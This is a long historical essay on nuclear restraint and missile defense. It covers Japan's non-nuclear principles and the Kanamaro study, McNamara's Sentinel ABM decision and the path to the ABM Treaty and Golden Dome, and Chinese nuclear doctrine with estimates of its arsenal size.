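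Sato had heard the argument for this in March 1967 from Teiji Yabe, a political scientist, and Kiichi Saeki, a former head of the National Defense College. A report that Kishi thinks they gave him argued that Japan could never match the Soviet arsenal, and that an independent bomb would look like distrust of the United States and could undermine the security treaty. The official who commissioned these studies believed the meeting strongly influenced Sato, though Kishi says this is hard to prove. Sato went further than the report on one point, as it had recommended that Japan prepare for the possibility of letting American nuclear weapons in.

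In January 1969 Sato privately told the departing American ambassador, Alexis Johnson, that the principles were "nonsense", according to The Japan Times' *Peace prize winner Sato called nonnuclear policy nonsense* (2000). The Diet endorsed them in 1971, and Sato later won the Nobel Peace Prize for them.

The ban on introducing nuclear weapons already had an exception. Under a secret understanding, American warships could carry them into Japanese ports without this counting as "introduction". Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse* reports that Reischauer and Japan's foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, reaffirmed this interpretation in April 1963. Japanese governments denied for decades that the deal existed. History News Network's *Could Japan Ever Become a Nuclear Weapons State?* recounts the uproar Reischauer caused in 1981 when he acknowledged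 that nuclear-armed ships regularly visited.

### The Kanamaro study

On the day Sato announced the four pillars, four scholars and writers met in Tokyo to begin the most detailed study of a Japanese bomb. They were the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana, the political scientist Yonosuke Nagai, the journalist Hisashi Maeda, and Michio Royama, a scholar of international politics. They called themselves the Kanamaro Society, after the first syllables of their surnames. The Cabinet Research Office had commissioned the study and received its two parts in September 1968 and January 1970.

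Kakihana was the main author of the first part, on technology and cost. Japan could not enrich uranium, so its bomb would have to use plutonium. The spent fuel from its reactors at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, could contain about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about a dozen bombs at eight kilograms each. But the reactors were under international inspection, and Japan would not have a plant to separate the plutonium before 1972. It would also need at least four test explosions, and about six years to produce a bomb. A missile guidance system would take at least eight years.

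The study estimated that a modest nuclear force would cost 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, or about $170 million a year at the exchange rate of the time. A small but more advanced force would cost 201.6 billion yen a year, about $560 million. The study concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a militarily useful force would be much harder. It left open whether Japan should build one.

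Royama, the main author of the second part, argued that Japan should not build a bomb. About half of Japan's people and most of its major industry lay along the Tokaido, the old road from Tokyo to Osaka, and Japan could not tolerate even one hydrogen bomb there. Its population was 3.6 times as concentrated as China's, so Japan would have more to lose in any exchange of threats with China. The American official George Rathjens had argued that a small arsenal could restrain a much stronger country. Royama's figures show why this might not work for Japan, since one weapon could destroy so much of the country.

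Royama also rejected the example of France, which had built a bomb despite American protection. Japan would face two nuclear enemies, while France faced only one. A French bomb did not threaten France's NATO allies, but a Japanese one would alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious. He thought stable deterrence required enemies to have a way to communicate, as Washington and Moscow did through their hotline, but Japan had no diplomatic relations with China and had not resolved its territorial dispute with the Soviet Union.

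Kishi concludes that the Cabinet Research Office probably wanted the study to persuade the public to support the non-nuclear policy. The first part's foreword already assumed that Japan would remain non-nuclear. Royama published nearly all of the second part in a book in March 1970, and the office printed it in its own journal that May. Kishi therefore thinks it is misleading to treat the study as evidence that the government secretly considered a bomb, as many people did when *Asahi Shimbun* revealed it in 1994. The study is weaker evidence of why Sato rejected a bomb, because it was probably meant to persuade and because he had announced the principles before its authors first met. Its technical estimates are still useful, because the authors conceded that Japan could make a bomb even though they were looking for reasons against one.

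### The secret paper on Okinawa

Okinawa, in Japan's southern islands, had been under American control since the Second World War. The United States kept nuclear weapons there, and Sato wanted the island back without them. American commanders wanted to still be able to use the island in a war.

The two governments had already discussed a similar problem in the Bonin Islands, a smaller group in the Pacific. In December 1967, weeks after Sato announced the three principles, Ambassador Johnson proposed telling Foreign Minister Takeo Miki in a top secret note that if the United States needed to store nuclear weapons there in an emergency, it would ask Japan and expect a favorable response. Johnson reported this in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State* (1967).

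Sato used Wakaizumi as a secret envoy on Okinawa. In November 1969, Sato and President Nixon agreed on the island's return. They also agreed, in a separate secret paper, that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back in a great emergency and that the existing storage sites would be kept ready. Only the offices of the president and the prime minister would hold copies of the paper. Wakaizumi revealed all this in his memoirs, which The Japan Times' *Nuclear pact ensured smooth Okinawa reversion* (2002) quotes. Okinawa returned to Japan in 1972.

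Sato promised voters that nuclear weapons would stay out of Japan but secretly agreed that the United States might bring them back. This undermined his third principle but not the first two, which were against possessing or making them. If anything, the secret agreement made a Japanese bomb less necessary, because it helped the United States keep nuclear weapons available nearby.

### Why ratification took six years

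While Washington and Moscow were negotiating the NPT, Japan was trying to protect the same arrangement. In December 1966 the Foreign Ministry insisted that the treaty must not stop Japan from letting American nuclear weapons in during an emergency, or from consulting Washington about them. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* shows that officials considered both rights indispensable. They also wanted the treaty to have a time limit, partly so that Japan could change its policy later.

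Some officials did not want Japan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1969 Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, argued that Japan could use its signature to bargain over Okinawa. He thought that if Japan and West Germany stayed out, their ability to build a bomb might help them press the nuclear powers to disarm. Japan signed early in 1970, shortly before the treaty took effect, but the governing Liberal Democratic Party agreed to sign only on condition that it could review the treaty carefully before ratification.

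The nuclear industry had worried since 1967 that international inspectors would expose its commercial secrets and treat Japan more strictly than Western Europe, which had its own inspection system. Negotiations with the International Atomic Energy Agency had largely settled these concerns by February 1974. Opposition in the Liberal Democratic Party lasted longer. Some members wanted to keep Japan's "free hand" to build a bomb, and Yasuhiro Nakasone, the party's secretary-general, wanted better protection for countries without nuclear weapons. Nixon had also shaken Tokyo's trust in 1971 by opening relations with Beijing without warning Japan.

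Miki, by then prime minister, announced in January 1975 that he would seek ratification. An internal Foreign Ministry paper that month argued that a Japanese bomb was unrealistic anyway, and that Japan needed to ratify soon to secure enriched uranium from the United States for its power plants. In April the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, went to Washington and discussed the wording of a statement reaffirming American protection. Party leaders expected Miki to obtain another such statement that summer. Even so, opponents within the party delayed the treaty, and Japan did not ratify it until 8 June 1976.

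### Weighing the explanations

American protection was the main reason Japan did not build a bomb. Wakaizumi, Yabe and Saeki, and the Foreign Ministry all relied on it in their arguments against a bomb, and Sato asked the United States to confirm it at his first meeting with Johnson and again in 1967. They also feared that Japan could lose that protection if it built a bomb.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this fear mattered. Suppose American protection alone has an 80 percent chance of deterring a Chinese attack, and a small Japanese force alone has a 40 percent chance. If each works independently, having both gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.6), or 88 percent. A Japanese bomb then adds 8 percentage points if the Americans stay but subtracts 40 if they leave, so it makes Japan safer only if the chance of their leaving is below one in six. The case for a bomb is stronger if Japan has less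 trust in American protection. If that protection is only 50 percent effective, the bomb adds 20 points if the Americans stay and subtracts 10 if they leave, so it makes Japan safer if the chance of their leaving is below two in three.

Public opinion also discouraged a Japanese bomb. The Stimson Center's *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance* traces Japanese restraint partly to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a December 1967 poll, 60 percent of respondents opposed Japanese nuclear weapons and 14 percent favored them. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, cited the poll in *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. He reported that no responsible leader was prepared to call openly for a change of policy, but that a few top conservatives thought Japan might eventually need a bomb and hoped to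 reduce the public's "nuclear allergy" in case it did. Public opposition probably made a weapons program politically impossible in the 1960s. But Sato still made secret agreements about American weapons, so public opposition cannot have been the only restraint on him.

Geography gave Japan good reason to doubt that its own bomb would protect it, but the country was just as exposed to attack without one. Cost is a weaker explanation. A force that could survive a Soviet attack might have been unaffordable, as Wakaizumi thought, but by Kakihana's estimates a rich industrial country could have afforded a smaller one.

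The civil nuclear industry made it easier to forgo a bomb, because Japan kept much of the knowledge and material it would need if it changed its mind. Samuels and Schoff cite scholars who disagree about whether this was deliberate. Mike Mochizuki thinks it made sense for Japan to keep at least a latent ability to build a bomb. Llewelyn Hughes rejects the term "nuclear hedging" but agrees that the door to a bomb "remains ajar". Wakaizumi, a government adviser, recommended keeping the option open in a 1964 report, but the report does not show that Sato built reactors for this purpose. The industry also gave Japan a reason to stay in the treaty, since its reactors needed American uranium.

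### The debate in 2026

Japan still has no nuclear weapons, but its government is reconsidering the ban on bringing them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, had long wanted to revise that ban, which is one of Japan's three non-nuclear principles. Her government plans to update the country's three main security documents by the end of 2026. In October she told the Diet that Japan continued to uphold the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the documents would word them, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Her defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has called since July for a debate on nuclear policy "without taboo".

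The government is considering keeping all three principles but adding an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to a 2010 statement to the Diet by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. He said that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain itself to the public. The ruling parties have begun talks, but the government has not made a final decision. It may also remove a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

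China objects to the change, which Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, calls the easiest first step toward a nuclear Japan. Lu points out that the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines that could visit Japanese ports. An exception for American weapons would publicly allow something close to what Sato accepted secretly in 1969, but it would not give Japan a bomb of its own.

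Most Japanese people still support the three non-nuclear principles, though polls differ on how many. In a July 2026 poll by the broadcaster NHK, 59 percent wanted to keep them and 33 percent did not, according to Sputnik's *Most Japanese Support Upholding the "Three Non-Nuclear Principles"* (2026). Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* reports a poll in which 76 percent supported them and 77 percent opposed sharing nuclear weapons with the United States.

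Support for a Japanese bomb is limited among specialists too. APLN's *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* concludes that the costs would outweigh the benefits unless the alliance with the United States broke down. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, surveyed Japanese strategic elites and found that most opposed acquiring nuclear weapons but could change their minds if the United States reduced its forces in the region or South Korea built a bomb.

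## Why was the Sentinel missile defense aimed at China?

On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told newspaper editors in San Francisco that the United States could not protect its cities from a Soviet missile attack and should not try. He then announced a $5 billion defense against Chinese long-range missiles, which did not yet exist. This anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would use a network of radars and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. Later that year he announced its name, Sentinel, according to a transcript at the LBJ Library (2025). McNamara had resisted such systems for years, but the Joint Chiefs and many in Congress wanted a large one, and China gave him a reason to build a small one instead.

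### Two arguments in one speech

According to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman 1967), nearly three-quarters of the speech dealt with the Soviet Union. McNamara began his argument with "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He said in the speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara 1967), that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 bombers. He said that 400 of the weapons on alert could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Soviets could do similar damage to the United States.

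A heavy American missile defense would not change this, because the Soviets would add enough missiles to get through it. McNamara called this cycle the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* (1967). He estimated that a heavy system would cost $40 billion and thought it would make Americans hardly any safer.

China would have far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. McNamara said that a Chinese attack would be "insane and suicidal" but that China's leaders might miscalculate, according to The Michigan Daily's *McNamara Discloses ABM To Prepare For Possible China Attack* (1967). He also thought a light defense would help against Chinese nuclear blackmail in Asia. Japan might trust American protection more if American cities were safer.

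McNamara also said the system could stop a missile that any country launched by accident and would give some of the Minuteman silos extra protection. Soviet planners could hardly ignore this protection, since theirs was the only hostile force that could threaten the silos.

### Spartan, Sprint and the arithmetic

Sentinel was to have two layers. Long-range radars would pick up approaching warheads and guide the Spartan, a large interceptor that would meet them in space, a few hundred miles away. The smaller and faster Sprint would attack whatever got through, less than 25 miles from the target. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they could destroy an incoming warhead without hitting it. Neither had yet flown in an interception test.

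Spartan's long range also eased a political problem. According to the Office of the Historian, earlier plans for a "thin" system covered 15 or 25 cities, and people elsewhere would have asked why the government was not protecting them. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that the new system would cover all American cities and most missile sites.

The same sources expected China to have 10 to 50 crude intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. These could kill between five and ten million Americans without a defense, but the sources said a defense could reduce deaths to below a million.

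A small model shows why the number of missiles mattered so much. In it, the United States has 400 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and fires no more than four at any object. Its radars cannot tell warheads from decoys. The chance that all four interceptors miss is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. None of these figures comes from the Sentinel program.

| Attack | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Warheads expected to get through |
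|---|---|---|---|
| 20 warheads, no decoys | 20 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 20 warheads, 380 decoys | 400 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 warheads, no decoys | 1,000 | 0.4 | 720 |
| 1,000 warheads, 4,000 decoys | 5,000 | 0.08 | 944 |

Against 20 plain warheads, the defense has about an 85 percent chance of stopping them all. Against 1,000 warheads with decoys, it makes little difference, and firing four interceptors at every object would take 20,000 interceptors. McNamara said in the speech that an enemy could defeat any such system by sending more warheads or dummies than there were interceptors. But the second row of the table shows that China could do this too if it learned to make good decoys.

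### A missile that came late

China's weapons tests had given American officials reasons to worry. On 27 October 1966 it launched a missile with a nuclear warhead, which flew across western China and exploded at Lop Nur. On 17 June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test, China exploded a hydrogen bomb with a yield of about three megatons.

The missile had a range of only about 400 miles, less than a tenth of what an intercontinental missile needs. TIME reported that in 1965, after China's second nuclear test, McNamara told a House subcommittee that China would not threaten the United States until after 1975. By January 1967 he was telling Congress that China could have its first intercontinental missiles in the early 1970s and a modest force by the middle of the decade. Three years later, American analysts had moved their estimate back by a year, according to a State Department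 memorandum, *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD* (Spiers 1970).

China did not test a missile at full intercontinental range until May 1980, and it deployed its first intercontinental missiles the next year. McNamara's 1965 forecast was better than the later ones, which may have reflected embarrassment at being surprised by the 1964 test. China was also in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and gave priority to shorter-range missiles that could reach its neighbors and American bases in Asia.

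### Was China a pretext?

McNamara's own papers suggest that he did not think China required a decision in 1967. In the Department of Defense's draft memorandum *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (December 1966), he listed three events forcing a decision: the Chinese missile test, a faster Soviet missile buildup, and the start of a Soviet ABM system around Moscow. He concluded that the Chinese threat alone did not justify starting production.

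*POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, the record of a White House meeting on 4 January 1967, includes the argument that "we can rely on normal deterrence" against China. Four percent of the B-52 force could deliver forty large bombs, which might cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties. The first Chinese missiles would also be unprotected and at known sites, so American forces could destroy them before launch. James Killian, formerly Eisenhower's science adviser, was willing to accept a thin missile defense if politics required one.

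In September McNamara repeated his January forecast of Chinese missiles but came to the opposite conclusion. The hydrogen bomb test in June meant that a future Chinese missile could do more damage, but it did not mean China would have one sooner. In an August *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), national security adviser Walt Rostow reported that McNamara had "some reservation about the dates" in the forecast but would use them in the speech anyway. Rostow added that the Chinese talked aggressively but behaved cautiously, and that there was "no reason for panic".

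Johnson was also under political pressure to deploy an ABM system. The Joint Chiefs had been asking for one for years, and the Soviet system around Moscow strengthened their case. McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. In May 1967 a headline read *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Defense Shaping Up as Big 1968 Issue*, and Johnson could expect the Republicans to use the issue against him. He had also spent most of a year trying to interest Moscow in talks on limiting missiles. At the Glassboro summit in New Jersey that June, he had McNamara explain to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

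China was more than an excuse for Sentinel. The Pentagon had been studying a defense against Chinese missiles before 1967, and an area defense of a few hundred Spartan interceptors made sense only against a small attack. The Chinese threat probably explains the kind of system McNamara chose, but pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs, with an election coming, better explains why he chose to build anything that year.

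The compromise pleased few people. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff had predicted that opponents would see a thin system as "a foot in the door" and supporters would find it grossly inadequate. TIME's *The Missing Card* described attacks from both sides within days of the speech. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, expected the thin system to "be thick before long". Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, came out against Sentinel after losing the 1968 election, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*.

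### Garwin and Bethe's critique

In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that China could get through Sentinel with fairly simple methods. Both had worked on nuclear weapons and advised the government on missile defense.

Their main argument concerned space, where Spartan was supposed to work. With no air to slow light objects down, a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a warhead at the same speed and can look much the same on radar. An attacker can also hide the warhead in clouds of chaff, thin metal wire that reflects radar. Or it can explode a nuclear weapon high above the defenses. The blast strips electrons from atoms in the air, and the resulting cloud absorbs or bends radar waves for minutes at a time, so other missiles can approach behind it. The defender's own nuclear interceptors can cause the same problem.

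A blackout is worse for the defense than the table indicates, because the calculation assumes that each interceptor fails independently. Under that assumption, firing four gives three chances to make up for a miss, but if the radar is blacked out, all four fail together. China could also bypass the system, for instance by launching short-range missiles from ships.

Defenders of Sentinel replied that China would have enough trouble building a working missile without also having to develop decoys. Good decoys would require flight tests and knowledge of American radars, and the Pentagon expected to improve the defense in the meantime. The Sprint interceptor also gave the defense a second chance to hit the warhead, because balloons and chaff slow down in the upper atmosphere and leave the heavier warhead exposed. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a defense research group, also argued on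 moral grounds that a government should prefer protecting its own people to relying entirely on its ability to kill another country's.

Sentinel's defenders were probably right that it could have protected the country well against the first Chinese missiles, but nobody knew how long that protection would last. Sprint's range was so short that it could protect only the area around its base, so most of the country would have depended on Spartan. Garwin and Bethe also shared Fulbright's fear that once a light system began to look inadequate, its supporters would demand a heavier one.

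### What Moscow could not know

*The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial on McNamara's speech about Sentinel, quotes his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system". He promised to resist these pressures, but he left office five months later.

Soviet planners had to consider what the United States could build in ten years. Radars that could track Chinese warheads could also track Soviet ones. The big radars take longest to build, so a country that already has them can add interceptors much faster.

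Soviet planners also had reason to worry about the system at its original size. If an American surprise attack destroyed all but 30 of 1,000 Soviet warheads, 400 interceptors would, in the model above, have nearly a four in five chance of stopping all 30. The system might therefore block Soviet retaliation even though it was useless against a full Soviet attack. McNamara did not think either side could carry out such a surprise attack, but Soviet planners could not rely on his opinion.

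Not everyone in Washington regarded this extra advantage as an accident. In May 1969, Kissinger told Nixon that banning ABMs was "probably not in our interest", partly because a ban would make it easier for the Soviets to retaliate after an American first strike (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

American diplomats repeatedly cited China to reassure the Soviets about missile defense. In an August 1967 letter to Rusk, published by the National Security Archive (1967), Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, said he had asked Dobrynin whether the Soviets thought Washington wanted to deny them a defense against China. Thompson told him the two countries were "in the same boat," and Dobrynin agreed. In May 1969, after another talk between the two men, their governments exchanged information on suspected missile sites in China. According to *Establishment of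 the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, a chapter of the State Department's published records, Thompson described about 15 suspicious installations near the Mongolian border, and Moscow replied two weeks later that it knew of 28 launching pads there.

The Soviets shared the American concern about China but still saw the American system as a threat. In February 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, assured Dobrynin that Americans meant it when they talked about a defense against China. Dobrynin replied that others in the US government had told him something different. Smith wrote in the State Department record that the Soviets plainly "did not accept our Chinese rationale".

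### From Safeguard to the ABM Treaty

By then Nixon had replaced Sentinel. The Army had begun choosing sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In March 1969 Nixon announced a modified system called Safeguard, which used the same interceptors at 12 sites farther from cities. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the first phase would protect two Minuteman missile fields, and defending cities against China would wait for the second. The Senate approved the program that August only after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. According to the biography, Safeguard's main purpose was leverage in the coming arms talks with Moscow.

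Those talks, SALT, began in November. In January 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited system able to protect them "against third country attacks". Nixon wrote beside this, "This is what they will insist on." Dobrynin seemed to confirm it in June, when he described the limited agreement that drew Nixon's attention. It would allow ABMs only against third countries.

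A rule allowing defenses only against third countries was difficult to write because no inspector could tell by looking at an interceptor whether it was meant for Chinese or American missiles. The negotiators could limit only what they could count or see from a satellite, such as the number of interceptors and the position of the radars.

The Americans had already proposed such a rule in April 1970, under which each country could defend only its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from Congress. The Soviets, who were already building a system around Moscow, accepted. Washington then spent more than a year trying to back out of its own proposal, asking for four missile-defense sites to the Soviets' one, then three, then two. Kissinger admitted privately in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale"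 for the missile sites. "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA", he said, using the abbreviation for the capital-only plan.

China mattered less and less in these arguments. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff advised him that a bargain with the Soviets was more important than a defense against future Chinese missiles, which Congress was unlikely to fund anyway. They calculated that in the worst case they considered for 1979, only about ten more Minuteman missiles would survive with the four planned Safeguard sites than with no defense.

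Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned defenses covering a whole country and allowed each side two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also restricted radars and barred both countries from giving ABM systems to others. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept the Moscow site, which the American *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* described as a defense against China, Britain and France too. The Americans kept the one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed it. Garwin concluded in a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1997) that Safeguard had ended up as little more than a test bed for software.

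The United States therefore gave up the defense against China that McNamara had announced. China benefited from a treaty it had not signed, without giving up anything in return. When it deployed intercontinental missiles in 1981, the United States had no interceptors to defend against them.

### Golden Dome

Concern about other third parties later helped end the ABM Treaty. In July 1999 President Bill Clinton signed a law committing the United States to a national missile defense "as soon as technologically possible". Its stated purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense*, was to stop limited attacks by "rogue" states. George W. Bush's administration had mainly North Korea and Iraq in mind, and it saw the treaty as an obstacle. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended six months later (Pugwash 2002).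 The United States then installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and told Russia and China that these were too few to stop their missiles.

President Donald Trump abandoned that reassurance. In January 2025 he ordered a much larger defense, later called Golden Dome, against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch, before they could release warheads and decoys. This would avoid the problem Garwin and Bethe found with Spartan. But satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given moment. Stopping twice as many missiles launched together from one place therefore takes roughly twice as many interceptors in orbit.

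China and Russia called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. Its supporters answer that cheaper rockets and better sensors have changed the costs since the 1960s, and that both countries were expanding or modernizing their missile forces before Trump announced it. Those forces could still overwhelm most defenses the United States might build. Chinese planners now worry, as Soviet planners did in 1967, that an American first strike might destroy so many of their missiles that the shield could stop the rest.

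## Was a nuclear-armed China as reckless as feared?

McNamara thought a Chinese nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, but he defended Sentinel partly by arguing that China's leaders might miscalculate. Some Americans doubted that those leaders were rational. So far China has behaved much as the calmer American analysts of 1963 expected. It has never used a nuclear weapon in war, and for decades it kept a small force that took a long time to prepare for launch. But it fired first on Soviet troops in 1969, reportedly helped Pakistan build a bomb, and has roughly tripled its arsenal since 2020.

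### What Mao said about nuclear war

Much of the fear came from Mao's own words. In a November 1957 speech in Moscow, he estimated that a third of the world's 2.7 billion people could die in a future war, then said it "would not be that bad" if half did (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, Mao 1957). He predicted that imperialism would be gone, socialism would cover the world, and the population would recover within a century.

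The rest of the speech is less alarming. Mao called the prospect "very scary" and assumed that the imperialists would start the war. He said he wanted fifteen years of peace, during which he expected China to overtake Britain in steel production. China had no bomb at the time, and Mao said it had only "grenades". He was telling other communists not to let American weapons intimidate them, and he did not propose to attack anyone. Still, a foreign government could reasonably worry about a leader who discussed more than a billion deaths this way.

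In January 1965, three months after the Chinese test, the American journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao about such remarks. *Interview with Mao* paraphrases most of the answers, as the terms of the interview required. Mao feared that his reputation was against him. He did not remember saying that China could survive a nuclear war because of its huge population, but said he might have and would not deny it. He called "paper tiger" a figure of speech and agreed that the bomb could kill people. If countries had to fight, he said, they should use conventional weapons. He also told Snow that mice and birds were thriving on Bikini, the Pacific atoll where the United States had tested nuclear bombs.

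In the United States, the columnist Stewart Alsop had helped to spread China's reputation for recklessness. Burr and Richelson cite his *Saturday Evening Post* column of 26 October 1963, "The Madness of Mao Tse-tung", published while he was arguing for the "nuclear sterilization" of China by force. If Mao was mad, the threat of retaliation might not stop him, and destroying his nuclear plants would look safer. Kennedy did not go that far in public, but at a press conference on 1 August he had called a future nuclear China a "menacing situation".

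Most officials worried less about a sudden attack than about what China might gain without one. A State Department paper of 1961 warned of "psychological dividends". Asians might conclude that communism was the "wave of the future", overestimate Chinese strength and give in to Beijing's demands. China might also support guerrillas more boldly if it thought its bomb would keep American troops away. Early that year, CIA analysts had written that any increase in the number of nuclear powers would raise the chances of "irrational and desperate action".

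### The forecasts of 1963

In the U.S. State Department's secret *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963), American intelligence agencies did not expect a first test, or even a small nuclear force, to lead China into open aggression or make it accept "significantly greater military risks". They thought China's leaders would see that the balance of power had not changed and that China still could not drive the United States out of Asia. They found it difficult to imagine China using nuclear weapons first in the next decade or so.

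The analysts then qualified their main forecast. They expected the Chinese to feel "very much stronger", to expect the United States to be more reluctant to fight on the Asian mainland, and probably to become more assertive. They did not rule out that China's leaders would dangerously overestimate their own strength. In a footnote, the acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that this contradicted the main forecast and that the evidence did not support it. The two statements were compatible, because a government can talk more aggressively without taking more risks. But with all these qualifications, the analysts could have claimed some success whatever China did.

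Its main forecast was still clear enough to check, although the analysts who made it were badly wrong about Chinese technology. They thought Lanzhou could produce weapons-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969, but it did so less than six months later. They judged Mao's intentions better, even though they had photographs of the plant. To assess his intentions, they could rely on China's past behavior and its obvious weakness.

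Other officials reached similar conclusions. The CIA's *Problems and Prospects in Communist China* judged that Beijing was "unlikely knowingly to assume great risks" and would probably use its army openly only to defend its borders or press its claims against India. In July 1963 Walt Rostow told Harriman that a small Chinese force would not convince anyone that it could serve as "an umbrella for aggression". Robert Johnson, whose studies helped turn the administration against an attack, also thought China's leaders were unlikely to make "gross public threats".

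### No first use and a few bombs

On the day of the test, China promised in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It said that it was building the bomb for defense and to break the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. It also said it would avoid both "adventurism" and "capitulationism", the two errors it had accused Khrushchev of in Cuba. The government proposed a summit of all countries to agree, as a first step, that nuclear powers would not use their weapons against each other or anyone else. But it also called the bomb an encouragement to revolutionaries around the world, one of the effects American officials feared.

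The size of China's force was better evidence of its intentions than the statement. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010), the most detailed study of Chinese thinking, draws on the published papers of Mao, his successor Deng Xiaoping and other leaders. It concludes that Mao and Deng saw two uses for nuclear weapons, deterring a nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and that neither expected to win a war with them. Mao said in 1960 that China might produce a few bombs but did not intend to use them. Deng told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation".

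Fravel and Medeiros call this posture assured retaliation. It requires enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage after an attack, but not an arsenal that matches the enemy's. "Limited deterrence" requires weapons to fight at every stage of a nuclear war, so that the enemy cannot win at any of them. Mao and Deng never specified how many weapons had to survive or how much damage was enough.

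Jeffrey Lewis, another American specialist, argued in 2007 that Chinese leaders thought deterrence was easy and needed only a few weapons. Fravel and Medeiros largely agree with his conclusion but not his method, because he inferred the leaders' beliefs from the size of the force, which could be small for other reasons. Their evidence from speeches and papers is more direct, though they acknowledge that such sources are scarce. Chinese leaders also had an interest in sounding peaceful. Li Bin, a Chinese scholar they cite, stresses Mao's concern with blackmail and describes China's strategy as countering nuclear coercion.

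The early force was very vulnerable. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them before launch. The bombers stood without shelters and could reach only Japan or the Soviet Far East. China launched one missile submarine in the 1980s, but it did not go on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s. China had no system to warn of incoming missiles. It reportedly had only four DF-5s, its first intercontinental missiles, in the early 1990s. It had about twenty by the later 1990s.

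China has never published the size of its arsenal, so the figures below are outside estimates. The first two come from data cited by Fravel and Medeiros. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists halved the accepted figure. The last three come from the Pentagon and from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a regular survey based on satellite images, official statements and other open sources.

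| Period | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| 1974 | About 75 |
| 1985 | Up to 151 |
| 1990s and early 2000s | About 400, later judged twice too high |
| Mid-2000s | About 200 |
| 2020 | Low 200s |
| 2023 | More than 500 |
| 2026 | About 620 |

In the mid-1980s the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times as large as China's. American officials kept expecting China to catch up faster than it did. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice as many as the Pentagon counted in 2020.

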